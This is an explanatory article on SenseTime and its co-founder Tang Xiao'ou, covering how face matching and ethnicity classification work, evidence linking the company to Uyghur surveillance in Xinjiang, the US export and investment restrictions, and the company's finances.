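# Tang Xiao'ou and SenseTime: surveillance allegations, US sanctions and the company's answer

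## Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime and how police use face recognition

Tang Xiao'ou (1968–2023) was a Chinese computer scientist who spent most of his career at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). In 2014 he co-founded SenseTime, which became one of China's leading face recognition companies. The United States restricted exports to the company in 2019 and American investment in it in 2021, saying its technology supported the surveillance of Uyghurs, which SenseTime denies. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim Turkic people who live chiefly in Xinjiang, in north-western China.

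The dispute is partly about what such software does. "Facial recognition" loosely refers to two functions. Face matching compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify the person. Attribute classification labels a person by traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, or whether they have a beard or wear a mask, without identifying them.

### Tang's research

Tang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 1990, a master's at the University of Rochester in 1991 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1996. These dates come from *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of the prospectus for SenseTime's 2021 stock market listing. According to Chan and Cheng (2023), in *China ‘AI dragon’ SenseTime plunges after surprise death*, he studied underwater robotics and computer vision at MIT. Computer vision is the use of computers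 to extract information from images. He became a professor in Hong Kong in 1998 and later spent a few years at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2001 he set up the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The university counts the laboratory among the pioneering institutes in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples.

The laboratory became known outside the field in April 2014 through *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014). The paper dealt with face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Lu and Tang tested their program, GaussianFace, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 public figures in varied poses and lighting. The program classified 98.52% of the pairs correctly, compared with 97.35%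 for the best earlier program and 97.53% for people. On a test of 6,000 pairs, the lead over people comes to about 60 pairs.

Much of the gain came from additional training data. Lu and Tang also trained the program on 20,000 matching and 20,000 non-matching pairs from each of four other photograph collections. One version scored 89.33% without these collections and 97.79% with all four.

GaussianFace beat the 97.53% that people scored on photographs cropped to the face. When people saw the uncropped pictures, with necks and shoulders visible, they scored 99.20%, which is better than GaussianFace. They were also judging unfamiliar faces, and humans are much better with faces they know. Lu and Tang said all this and wrote that beating the human score "may only be symbolically significant".

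The record did not last long. By June, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) had reached 99.15% on the same benchmark with a deep neural network, described in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*. A year and a half later, *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) counted eleven methods above 99%, the best at 99.77%. Five of the benchmark's pairs were mislabeled, so the practical ceiling was 99.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

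### The company and Tang's place in it

SenseTime came out of this circle. The prospectus names Tang as founder and lists four co-founders. Xu Li had been a postdoctoral fellow at CUHK and joined from the computer maker Lenovo in March 2015. Xu Bing was a doctoral student in Tang's laboratory. Wang Xiaogang, a co-author of the June 2014 paper, was Tang's brother-in-law, and Yang Fan came from Microsoft. Investors valued the company at $206 million in its first funding round in 2015 and at $13 billion in the last round before the listing, according to the prospectus chapter *History and Corporate Structure*. By then SenseTime sold software for phones and cars, and a platform for city authorities called SenseFoundry, which the company said had helped manage 11 cities with more than ten million people each.

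SenseTime's 2021 prospectus describes Tang as founder and executive director, responsible for research strategy and university partnerships. He became executive director in August of that year. Xu Li was executive chairman and chief executive and ran daily operations. Some biographical accounts call Tang the company's chairman, but the filings do not support this.

Tang did not manage SenseTime, but he could outvote all the other shareholders together on most questions. After the listing he was to hold 20.75% of the company, in a class of stock that carried ten votes a share, and SenseTime put his portion of the votes on those questions at 70.22%. Chan and Cheng give his stake as 21%, from the 2022 annual report.

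Tang died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023) cites "health issues" without naming an illness, and notes that he was also director of the Shanghai AI Lab. Xu Li signed the notice to the stock exchange, *Passing of the Controlling Shareholder and Executive Director* (2023), as SenseTime's executive chairman. On the next trading day the company's shares fell as much as 18% and closed 11% lower. Under the exchange's rules, the extra votes attached to Tang's 6.9 billion shares lapsed when he died. Yicai Global's *SenseTime Sinks After Chinese AI Startup's Co-Founder, Biggest Shareholder Dies* reported that the company expected the shares to convert one for one into ordinary voting stock.

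SenseTime is a group of companies, and American restrictions apply to particular legal entities. The parent, SenseTime Group Inc., is a Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Its direct subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, is a Hong Kong company that it wholly owns, according to SenseTime's *Definitions*. This is the company that the US Treasury named in December 2021, and it had no publicly traded securities of its own, according to SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus*. The group's operating companies in mainland China include Beijing SenseTime, founded in November 2014, and Shenzhen SenseTime, founded in May 2015. Both sell software, and the parent wholly owns both through intermediate companies.

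### Face matching

To match a face, a detection program first finds the faces in a camera frame, then usually rotates and scales each one so that the eyes and mouth sit in a standard position. A neural network converts each aligned face into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. The individual numbers need not correspond to recognisable features, such as the length of the nose. The system compares two faces by measuring the distance between their lists, which should be small if the pictures show the same person and large if they don't.

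Sun and colleagues trained their network on two tasks at once to get this effect. In one, the network identified which person in the training data a photograph showed, which pushed the lists of numbers for different people apart. In the other, it determined whether two photographs showed the same person, which pulled the lists for one person together. The lists also worked for people who had not appeared in the training data. Police use depends on this, because officers can then add a new face to a database without retraining the network.

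The system then compares the list from the camera with the lists in a database, which might hold a few hundred wanted people or every holder of an identity card. Each comparison yields a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the lists have nothing in common. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the system sends an alert, typically with the stored name and the camera's location and time, and an officer decides what to do.

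Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the people the police are looking for but also stops more strangers by mistake. The size of the database matters too. A verification test compares one pair of photographs at a time, while a police search compares each passer-by with every stored face, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. This is why *The MegaFace Benchmark* argued for testing with a million faces. Earlier large evaluations had used visa photographs and mugshots, and even on those, recognition was 90% for a database of 1.6 million people. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, but a score on a few thousand pairs of celebrity photographs does not measure how well a street camera performs.

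### Attribute classification

Attribute classification also starts by detecting a face (or the whole figure) in a camera frame, but it then predicts the person's traits. Developers train a program on photographs that people have labeled, for example "beard" or "no beard", and the program gives each new face a score for each trait. It needs no database of known people and doesn't output a name.

Many uses of this are mundane, such as estimating the ages of a shop's customers or spotting people in a hospital who aren't wearing masks. Technically, ethnicity is one more label. If developers label enough training photographs as Uyghur or not Uyghur, the program will pick up whatever differences in appearance correlate with those labels, however unreliable they are as a guide to a person's ethnicity.

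The two functions allow different searches, though. Face matching looks for a particular face, so somebody must already have put that person on a list, for good reasons or bad. An ethnicity label lets an operator search for every man labelled Uyghur who passed a railway station that morning, or set an alert for the next one, even if none of them has done anything to attract attention. The police can then run face matching on the results to find the men's names.

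Suppose cameras in a city record 1,000,000 passers-by, of whom 10,000 (1%) belong to a minority. A classifier used to search for members of that minority is right 95% of the time, both for them and for everyone else.

- Of the 10,000 members, it flags 9,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 990,000 others, it wrongly flags 5%, or 49,500.

That makes 59,000 flags, of which 9,500, or about 16%, are correct. Roughly five in six flags are of people outside the group, even though the classifier is "95% accurate", because a small error rate among the many people outside the group produces more flags than a high success rate among the few people in it.

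If half of the million passers-by were members instead, the same classifier would flag 475,000 members and 25,000 others, so 95% of its flags would be correct. The same software would produce mostly false flags in an eastern Chinese city with few Uyghurs and mostly correct ones in a Xinjiang town with many. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection to the practice, because even a perfect classifier would flag 10,000 people in the first city with no evidence against any of them.

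### Detentions and police data in Xinjiang

Mass incarceration in Xinjiang began with unprecedented intensity in 2017 and took two forms, according to the Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026): camps outside any judicial process, and prisons for people given long sentences after rushed criminal proceedings. The US Treasury's press release *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* (December 2021) put the number of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities detained at more than one million. The authorities publish so little about the cases that outsiders have to estimate, but recent accounts agree on the order of magnitude of the number still held. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; China* (2026) says several hundred thousand Uyghurs "remain unjustly imprisoned", and SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention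 campaigns since WWII'* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of people from Uyghur and other minorities in facilities that are still expanding. The average prison term is close to ten years and there have been no mass pardons, the Xinjiang Victims Database reported in September 2026, so a sentence of average length that began in 2017 or 2018 would end around 2027 or 2028.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the Xinjiang police system that combines surveillance data and flags people for investigation. According to the US Treasury, it has created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs, tracks their movements, whom they meet and what they read, and uses the data to determine who might be a threat. The Treasury cites unnamed reports that police then sent some of these people to camps without charge or trial. It also cites press reports that the technology looks exclusively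 for Uyghurs based on their appearance, which describes attribute classification by ethnicity. The Chinese government rejects the charges of abuse. It dismissed the UN Human Rights Office's August 2022 report, which concluded that abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute … crimes against humanity" (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and it holds that human rights in China are its "internal affair" (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*). The US State Department has gone further than the UN office, and since January 2021 it has assessed that China's policies in the region amount to both genocide and crimes against humanity.

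## What links SenseTime to the surveillance of Uyghurs

Nobody disputes that SenseTime sold to Chinese police. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought its surveillance systems. The company said its technology had helped police in Guangzhou, in southern China, identify more than 2,000 suspects and arrest more than 800. SenseTime does dispute having a role in Xinjiang, and the evidence for one varies in strength. Some of it concerns whether the company could make software that picks out Uyghurs. Some concerns sales to police in Xinjiang, either directly or through a business that SenseTime part-owned. Evidence that police there ran its software on people matters most and is the hardest to find.

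### The policing venture with Leon

Leon Technology is a police surveillance contractor based in Xinjiang. In August 2017 one of its spokespeople said that the region's security industry offered "a market opportunity with huge and unlimited potential", because Xinjiang had a large Muslim population and the government was spending heavily to watch it (The China Project, *Xinjiang and the global rise of mass surveillance*, 2023). Also in 2017, Leon and the camera maker Dahua won a $61 million surveillance project in Xinjiang's Qiemo County, according to Healy's *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021). The project included equipment that records the identifiers of nearby phones and other wireless devices. Police can match these identifiers with camera footage to follow people.

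SenseTime and Leon set up a company called Tangli Technology in November 2017. The Financial Times, quoted in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019), described it as a "smart policing" venture in which SenseTime held 51%. In April 2019 the newspaper reported that SenseTime had sold this stake to Leon, and said it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in Xinjiang. Leon said that Tangli would continue with its strategy and that its research team had mastered the key technologies.

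Two other accounts of the sale differ from the Financial Times report, which is the most credible of the three because it appeared when the sale happened and identified both the company and the buyer. Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, treats Tangli as SenseTime's partner in the venture, when Tangli was the venture. Lau (2021), in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*, wrote that SenseTime had sold 51% of Leon itself, which makes little sense because Leon was the buyer. Lau gives the same percentage and roughly the same date as the Financial Times, so she was probably describing the same deal and got the company wrong. An owner of Leon would have had a share in everything Leon built, including the Qiemo project, but SenseTime owned only most of a joint venture with Leon.

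The link is still substantial. SenseTime set up a policing business with a Xinjiang surveillance contractor in the first year of the mass detentions and kept its majority stake for up to 17 months. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement, reported by Hawkins, that it does no business with security forces in Xinjiang.

It is less clear whether Tangli sold anything to the police. Hawkins writes that it provided data analysis and surveillance for police in Xinjiang. But the Financial Times used almost the same words about Leon, and Hawkins mistakes Tangli for the partner, so she may be describing Leon. None of these accounts identifies a police force that bought from Tangli or a place where it installed SenseTime's software. The venture shows that SenseTime intended to sell, and gives good reason to suspect that it did.

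*The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China*, written by Darren Byler for the Newlines Institute, quotes a SenseTime spokesperson as saying that the company's software was "being used in Xinjiang" and had received "some good feedback" there. Byler took the remark from *We Have Been Harmonized*, a 2019 book by the journalist Kai Strittmatter. Byler's article first attributed it to Megvii, a rival face recognition company, and the institute corrected this on information from Strittmatter, which makes the attribution to SenseTime somewhat firmer. But the quoted words do not identify the product, the customer or the date, and SenseTime also sells software that has nothing to do with policing. The company later told Hawkins that its technology was not used in Xinjiang, which contradicts the earlier remark unless one of the two statements is narrower than it sounds.

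### The SenseNets database

On 13 February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, disclosed that a Chinese face recognition company called SenseNets had left a database open to anyone on the internet. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the records included people's identity card numbers, birthdays, addresses, ethnicity and employers. Li, in *SenseNets*, counts about 6.7 million location points linked to people, with labels like "mosque", "hotel" and "internet cafe", and more than 2.5 million people tracked in Xinjiang. EFF, an American digital rights group, puts the number of people at about 2.6 million and describes the tracking as live. According to Hawkins, 28% of these people were Uyghurs, which comes to roughly 700,000.

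SenseNets worked with Chinese police, and Gevers told Hawkins that the database was "clearly meant" for security purposes. When Li called SenseNets' listed number, a representative said that nobody there handled the media and that there was no need for an interview.

SenseTime formed SenseNets with NetPosa, a video processing company, and held 49% of SenseNets until it sold its stake in 2018, some months before the exposure. A SenseTime spokesperson, Kang Ho, told Hawkins that the company sold "out of business considerations".

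The database is the clearest evidence here of actual surveillance in Xinjiang, because it recorded real people's movements. How much it reflects on SenseTime depends on when the tracking began and whose software SenseNets ran, and the published accounts establish neither. If SenseNets was already collecting locations in early 2018, it did so while SenseTime owned nearly half of it. SenseNets, a face recognition company that SenseTime co-founded, may well have used SenseTime's algorithms, but none of the accounts confirms it. Newlines Institute goes too far in calling SenseNets a subsidiary with which SenseTime surveilled 2.5 million people. A 49% holding is normally a minority stake, and SenseTime had sold it by the time Gevers found the data.

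The ethnicity labels probably came from official records, because they appeared alongside identity numbers and home addresses, and Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity. If so, we can't tell from them whether SenseNets had software that guessed ethnicity from a face.

### Police systems that pick out Uyghurs

Evidence of such software came two months later, on 14 April 2019, when the New York Times published Paul Mozur's investigation into police systems that classify people as Uyghur or not by their appearance. He relied on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, and the newspaper reviewed police databases, procurement documents and the AI companies' advertising, according to The China Project.

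The findings mostly concern places far from Xinjiang. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, the authorities used a system to check whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month. Police also used the technology to target Uyghurs in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought it since 2018. One purchasing document from Shaanxi province specified cameras that could "identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Few Uyghurs live in these places, so most of the flags there were probably false.

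Mozur named five companies in connection with the technology: Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision. IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers video surveillance, summarises the Times as saying that SenseTime and three of the others had "developed and advertised" such software. Advertising would suggest that the companies were offering the software, not just that they could make it. But The China Project's account and IPVM's both list SenseTime without linking it to a specific city, contract or product. The investigation is strong evidence that police used ethnicity classification, but it supports only the claim that SenseTime could make such software, and perhaps that it marketed it. The company's general answer, given to Hawkins the following year, was that nobody had ever used its technology for unethical ends.

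Police demand for the function extended to the national level. In his report for the Uyghur Tribunal, Healy, who was IPVM's government director, describes a 2017 draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security for face recognition in surveillance systems. Its list of features included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft, but a similar standard published the same year included "ethnicity" and "skin color" without specifying any group. Officially these features are only recommended, although a supplier of the standards advised treating them as mandatory. Local tenders were more explicit. Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, wanted software to analyse the age, sex and ethnicity of passers-by, and whether they wore glasses or were Uyghurs.

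As IPVM itself points out, tenders like these do not make clear who supplies the software. They establish what the police wanted to buy.

### The 2019 patent application

The most specific document about SenseTime and ethnicity is the company's own patent application, filed in July 2019, for a way of searching images of people. As Healy describes it, the software gives each person tags, such as age group and ethnicity, and a user enters a combination of tags to retrieve everyone who matches. One example is a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". The possible ethnicity tags were either Han (China's majority group), non-Han and unknown, or Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown.

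IPVM found the application and shared it with the BBC in January 2021. BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* adds that the stated purpose was more efficient "security protection", and that another example involved a Uyghur wearing a mask. A SenseTime spokeswoman called the references "regrettable". She said the company had begun to develop its code of AI ethics in mid-2019 and that the application predated the code. SenseTime also promised to update the filing.

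The dates support only part of this reply. Lau reports that when Washington restricted exports to SenseTime in October 2019, the company said it was still "actively developing" the code. The application therefore came before the code was finished. But July is the middle of the year, so by SenseTime's own account it filed the application at about the time it started work on the code. Without exact dates for both, nobody can say whether the filing or the work came first.

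The code may not be the right standard for judging the filing, because SenseTime hardly needed a written code to see that the example was a problem. By July 2019, three months had passed since a front-page New York Times story on the ethnic profiling of Uyghurs had named SenseTime among other companies, and SenseTime had already sold its share of the Leon venture. In its defence, a patent application can take months to draft, and the people who draft it may not follow news about the company. That would make the filing careless, which is roughly what SenseTime conceded with the word "regrettable".

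A patent applicant has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out, but does not have to have built or sold it. Drafters add examples to illustrate the idea and to keep its scope wide. Discussing a filing of its own that mentioned ethnicity, Baidu, the Chinese search company, told BBC News that such notes explain the technology and do not represent "the expected implementation of the invention". This argument has some force, because the wording in SenseTime's application is nearly identical to that in one Megvii had filed a month earlier, which also listed Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. These categories overlap, since a Han person is also a non-Uyghur. They read more like phrases copied from a common specification than the output of a finished classifier, though this is a guess.

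Training an ethnicity classifier also takes thousands of Uyghur faces, Healy estimates, and probably thousands of hours of work to assemble them. A company can write the word "Uyghur" in a patent application without doing that work.

For several of SenseTime's competitors, Healy had better evidence than patents:

- A Huawei test report from January 2018 recorded that Megvii's "Uyghur alarm" had passed when run with Huawei's equipment.
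- An Alibaba guide for software developers listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the attributes its service could detect.
- A Dahua document from December 2019 offered police "Real-time Uyghur warnings".

His entry on SenseTime is based only on the patent application. The application shows that the company thought searching for Uyghurs was a use worth describing. This is evidence of intent and weaker evidence of capability, but not of a sale or of use in Xinjiang. The US Treasury nevertheless relied on SenseTime's patent filings when it acted against the company in December 2021.

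Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch argued to BBC News that any company selling video surveillance to the Chinese police has to meet their requirements, which include detecting ethnicity. If she is right, SenseTime would have needed this function, since it had sold to more than 40 police forces by late 2018. The inference is reasonable, and the tenders that Healy collected support it, but they don't prove it. Not every tender asked for ethnicity detection, and a contractor combining several companies' products could have obtained that function from another supplier.

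### Procurement records

Contracts could settle the question of sales, and two large studies have examined Chinese purchasing records. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to mid-May 2020. They found that the authorities in Xinjiang target every member of certain ethnic and religious groups, while those elsewhere mostly look for particular suspects or categories of people. One notice from Shawan County in Xinjiang called for 70 new face recognition cameras, 50 of them in mosques, according to The China Project's *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* (2020). Batke and Ohlberg also confirmed that some of the systems requested outside Xinjiang profiled Uyghurs. They do not name SenseTime in their summary, and they caution there that the country's surveillance systems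 are only partly coordinated and their effectiveness is uncertain, so a purchase does not prove that a system worked as advertised.

The newer study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), focuses on suppliers. Written for the Washington research group C4ADS, it maps surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged records that contained at least two, because a single term might turn up in an order for traffic lights or school computers. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that this produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a public security bureau, the local police authority, as the buyer.

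SenseTime is not among the top three suppliers of those contracts. Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology had 14, the Xinjiang branch of China Mobile had ten and CCS Public Information Industry had seven. Together they had about 8% of the total, and most of the contracts went to firms with only a few each, so SenseTime's absence from the top three is weak evidence that it wasn't involved. C4ADS also acknowledges that the authorities may never publish their most sensitive contracts.

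SenseTime's indirect sales would be hard to find even in complete records. According to Hawkins, its chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg News in September 2019 that police used the company's technology after buying it through third parties. Kang said that some government contracts came from state-owned companies that specialise in smart-city projects. The procurement notice for such a deal would normally list the state-owned company as the seller, and SenseTime's name might appear only in a technical annex or not at all.

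## How the US restrictions work and what they did to SenseTime

Between 2019 and 2025, three US departments put SenseTime on three lists, each with its own legal test and consequences. None of the departments had to show that police in Xinjiang had used SenseTime's software on anyone. They also named different parts of the group. The Commerce Department listed "Sense Time" at an address in Beijing, the Treasury named SenseTime Group Limited in Hong Kong, and the Defense Department named the Cayman parent. These differences explain much of what the restrictions did and didn't do.

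### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations, and anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules needs a licence. Those items include American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that depend on them. Commerce added SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations to the list on 9 October 2019.

The test for adding an organisation to the Entity List is fairly low. The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives it as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials don't have to publish those facts.

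The officials sorted the 28 organisations into two groups. They listed Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and a police college for "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy, and eight companies for "enabling" such activities. Besides SenseTime, the eight included its rivals Megvii and Yitu and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. One sentence in the rule implicates all 28 in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The rule gives no evidence specific to SenseTime, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials relied on the Leon venture, the SenseNets database, press reports or something secret.

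A supplier can apply for a licence, but Commerce reviews applications for nearly all items under a presumption of denial. It considers a few categories case by case, such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so a supplier still needs a licence if the order names another firm but the goods are for the listed company.

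A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep SenseTime on the list even if all the others think the reasons for listing it no longer apply.

An early effect of the listing was that MIT, Tang's old university, said it was reviewing the AI research alliance it had formed with SenseTime in 2018. The law did not require MIT to end the alliance. The Entity List restricts what people supply to a listed company but does not restrict the money that company gives to others, and published research falls outside the export rules. MIT did have to consider its reputation and any software or equipment it might share with SenseTime.

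The listing applied to the named organisation and did not automatically cover subsidiaries that were separate legal entities. In 2021, Axios reported on SenseTime's use of a Shanghai subsidiary that was not on the list. Such a subsidiary could buy American technology for itself without the special licence if the listed company had no part in the deal. An American supplier would have trouble checking this if the companies shared engineers and software.

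Commerce published a rule in September 2025 to close the gap by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would reach only companies that a listed company owns. If the 2019 entry refers to Beijing SenseTime, the rule would cover that company's subsidiaries but might not cover a sister company that the group holds through a different chain of companies.

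### Chips

SenseTime needs large numbers of specialised chips to train and run its models, and the best ones are American designs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, a much broader policy that overlaps with the Entity List. SenseTime would therefore have trouble buying these chips even if it had never sold a camera system to the police.

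The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is also general. It covers data centres outside China that rent out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rule would limit SenseTime's access to American chips abroad even if the company were removed from the Entity List.

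By 2024 SenseTime was describing a move to Chinese chips, and its latest accounts suggest the move is well advanced. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chip makers had their hardware ready to run its open model SenseNova U1 on the day of release. The company also plans a centre in Hong Kong with Chinese chips and a capacity of 40,000 petaflops by 2030, where a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Everything it operated in August 2026 had a combined capacity of 48,000 petaflops.

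The change has taken a lot of engineering. SenseTime reports using mainstream Chinese chips at up to 2.5 times the manufacturer's baseline efficiency, measured as the share of a chip's theoretical capacity that does useful work. This is an achievement, but it also implies that the chips perform well below their potential until someone rewrites the software around them. SenseTime hasn't switched over completely, either. It says it spreads one stage of training across "both domestic and advanced compute", where "advanced" presumably means foreign chips.

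It is unclear how much the US restrictions have cost SenseTime, or how much of that cost comes from the Entity List. The listing gave the company three years to start adapting before the chip export controls of October 2022, though it is uncertain how much that helped. Since then, both restrictions have limited its access to US technology.

### The Treasury's ban on trading

On 10 December 2021 the Treasury put SenseTime Group Limited on its NS-CMIC List, which names Chinese military-industrial complex companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy or sell. The legal ground was the company's ownership of all of Shenzhen SenseTime, which the Treasury placed in China's surveillance technology sector, and not any military work. The president's order behind the list also covers any company that owns or controls a business that operates, or has operated, in that sector.

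Read literally, the test would cover a firm that had never sold anything in Xinjiang. The U.S. Treasury also gave a more specific reason: Shenzhen SenseTime had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It cited the company's patent applications and published no other evidence of a working program. Its finding concerned the company's sector and capabilities, and it did not say that police had used the program on anyone.

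In the same announcement, the Treasury sanctioned Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, the former and acting chairmen of the Xinjiang government, under a different order aimed at serious human rights abuse. That order froze their property in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. Neither measure applied to SenseTime. Its bank accounts were untouched, and Americans could still do business with it within the export rules.

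Even a law firm's note to clients, WilmerHale's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology*, overstated the Treasury's finding. It describes the government as highlighting serious human rights abuse "perpetrated by SenseTime". The Treasury encouraged this confusion by announcing the ban on Human Rights Day under a headline about perpetrators of abuse.

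SenseTime's lawyers saw a way around the ban. The Treasury had named the Hong Kong subsidiary, but the shares about to go on sale belonged to its Cayman Islands parent. On a literal reading, the ban covered only the subsidiary's shares, which were not publicly traded, so Americans could still trade the parent's shares.

The argument has some merit. When the Treasury freezes a company's assets, the freeze also covers anything that company owns at least half of, but the December announcement applied this rule only to the people and organisations whose property it froze. Even if the rule had applied to SenseTime, it would have covered the named company's subsidiaries, not its parent. However, the ban also covers securities "designed to provide investment exposure" to the named company's securities, and the measure was plainly meant to keep American money out of SenseTime, so a cautious bank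 would not have wanted to rely on the argument.

### The share offering

The Treasury acted on 10 December, the day SenseTime was due to price its shares for a listing in Hong Kong. The company did not set a price that day, and on the 13th it postponed the offering. It relaunched the sale on the 20th, and its shares began trading on the 30th, 13 days later than planned.

The offering was for 1.5 billion shares at no more than HK$3.99 each:

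1.5 billion × HK$3.99 = HK$5.985 billion, or about US$767 million at HK$7.80 to the dollar.

SenseTime sold the shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of its range, and raised HK$5.775 billion, or about US$740 million, before costs. That was about US$27 million less than it would have raised at the top of the range. The ban may explain some of the difference, but companies that face no such ban also often price at the bottom of their range.

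SenseTime excluded US investors from the relaunched offering despite its lawyers' argument, but other buyers made up for them. Cornerstone investors, who commit before an offering to buy a fixed amount and hold it for some months, had promised about $450 million before the ban and promised about $512 million after it. The later figure was roughly two thirds of the whole sale, and Chinese state-backed funds were prominent among the investors behind it.

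Activists complained, correctly, that SenseTime had still raised its money. The ban delayed the sale by about two weeks and changed who bought the shares. It may also have made later fundraising harder, because SenseTime has lost money for years and has had to keep going back to investors without access to one of the largest pools of capital in the world. That effect can't be measured directly, since nobody knows what price American buyers would have paid.

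Investors already knew about the US ban when they paid HK$3.85 a share in SenseTime's offering, so the ban can't be the whole reason the shares fell afterwards. The shares were well above the offer price six months after the ban, then lost nearly half their value in one day in June 2022, when early shareholders became free to sell. They stood at HK$1.18 after the half-year results of 2024, according to The Standard's *SenseTime still in the red*. On 27 August 2026 they touched HK$1.42, which valued the company at about HK$60 billion (TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*) and was 63% below the offer price.

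### Revenue since the restrictions

SenseTime's business has changed a great deal since the listing. Its "Smart City" division, which sold systems to local authorities, brought in nearly half its revenue in 2021 and less than a third in 2022. The company no longer reports the division's revenue separately. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and video, has replaced it as the main source of revenue. The figures below are in billions of yuan.

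| First half of | Revenue | Generative AI | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.74 | 1.05 (60.4%) | about 0.51 |
| 2025 | 2.36 | 1.82 (77.0%) | 0.44 (18.5%) |
| 2026 | 2.91 | 2.33 (79.9%) | 0.50 (17.1%) |

The computer vision figure for 2024 is calculated from the 14.8% fall that Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Aug 29* (2025) reported for the following year. The 17.1% for 2026 includes software for other customers as well as city surveillance, so city surveillance alone is probably much smaller. However, 17.1% isn't a strict upper limit, because SenseTime also lists "city-level intelligent scenarios" among the uses of its computing services, which it doesn't count as computer vision.

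There is little evidence that sanctions drove SenseTime out of surveillance. Chinese authorities bought its city systems, and they needed no American permission to order more. A more likely cause is that many customers pay late. At the end of June 2026, customers owed SenseTime 3.26 billion yuan on bills more than three years old, which was 46.3% of everything they owed it (Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026)). That puts the total at about 7 billion yuan, more than the company's entire 2025 revenue of 5.01 billion. The oldest bills date from mid-2023 or earlier, when city contracts were a larger part of the business, so local governments and their contractors probably owe much of the money. SenseTime would have a commercial reason to sell less to customers like these even if it were not on the Entity List.

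The losses also have a simpler explanation than sanctions, which is research spending. In the first half of 2026 SenseTime spent 1.76 billion yuan on research and development, more than its gross profit of 1.21 billion. It still reported a net profit of 617 million, its first since listing, because its investments in other AI companies had risen in value. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) reports that these gains covered operating losses. On the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes such gains, it lost 386 million.

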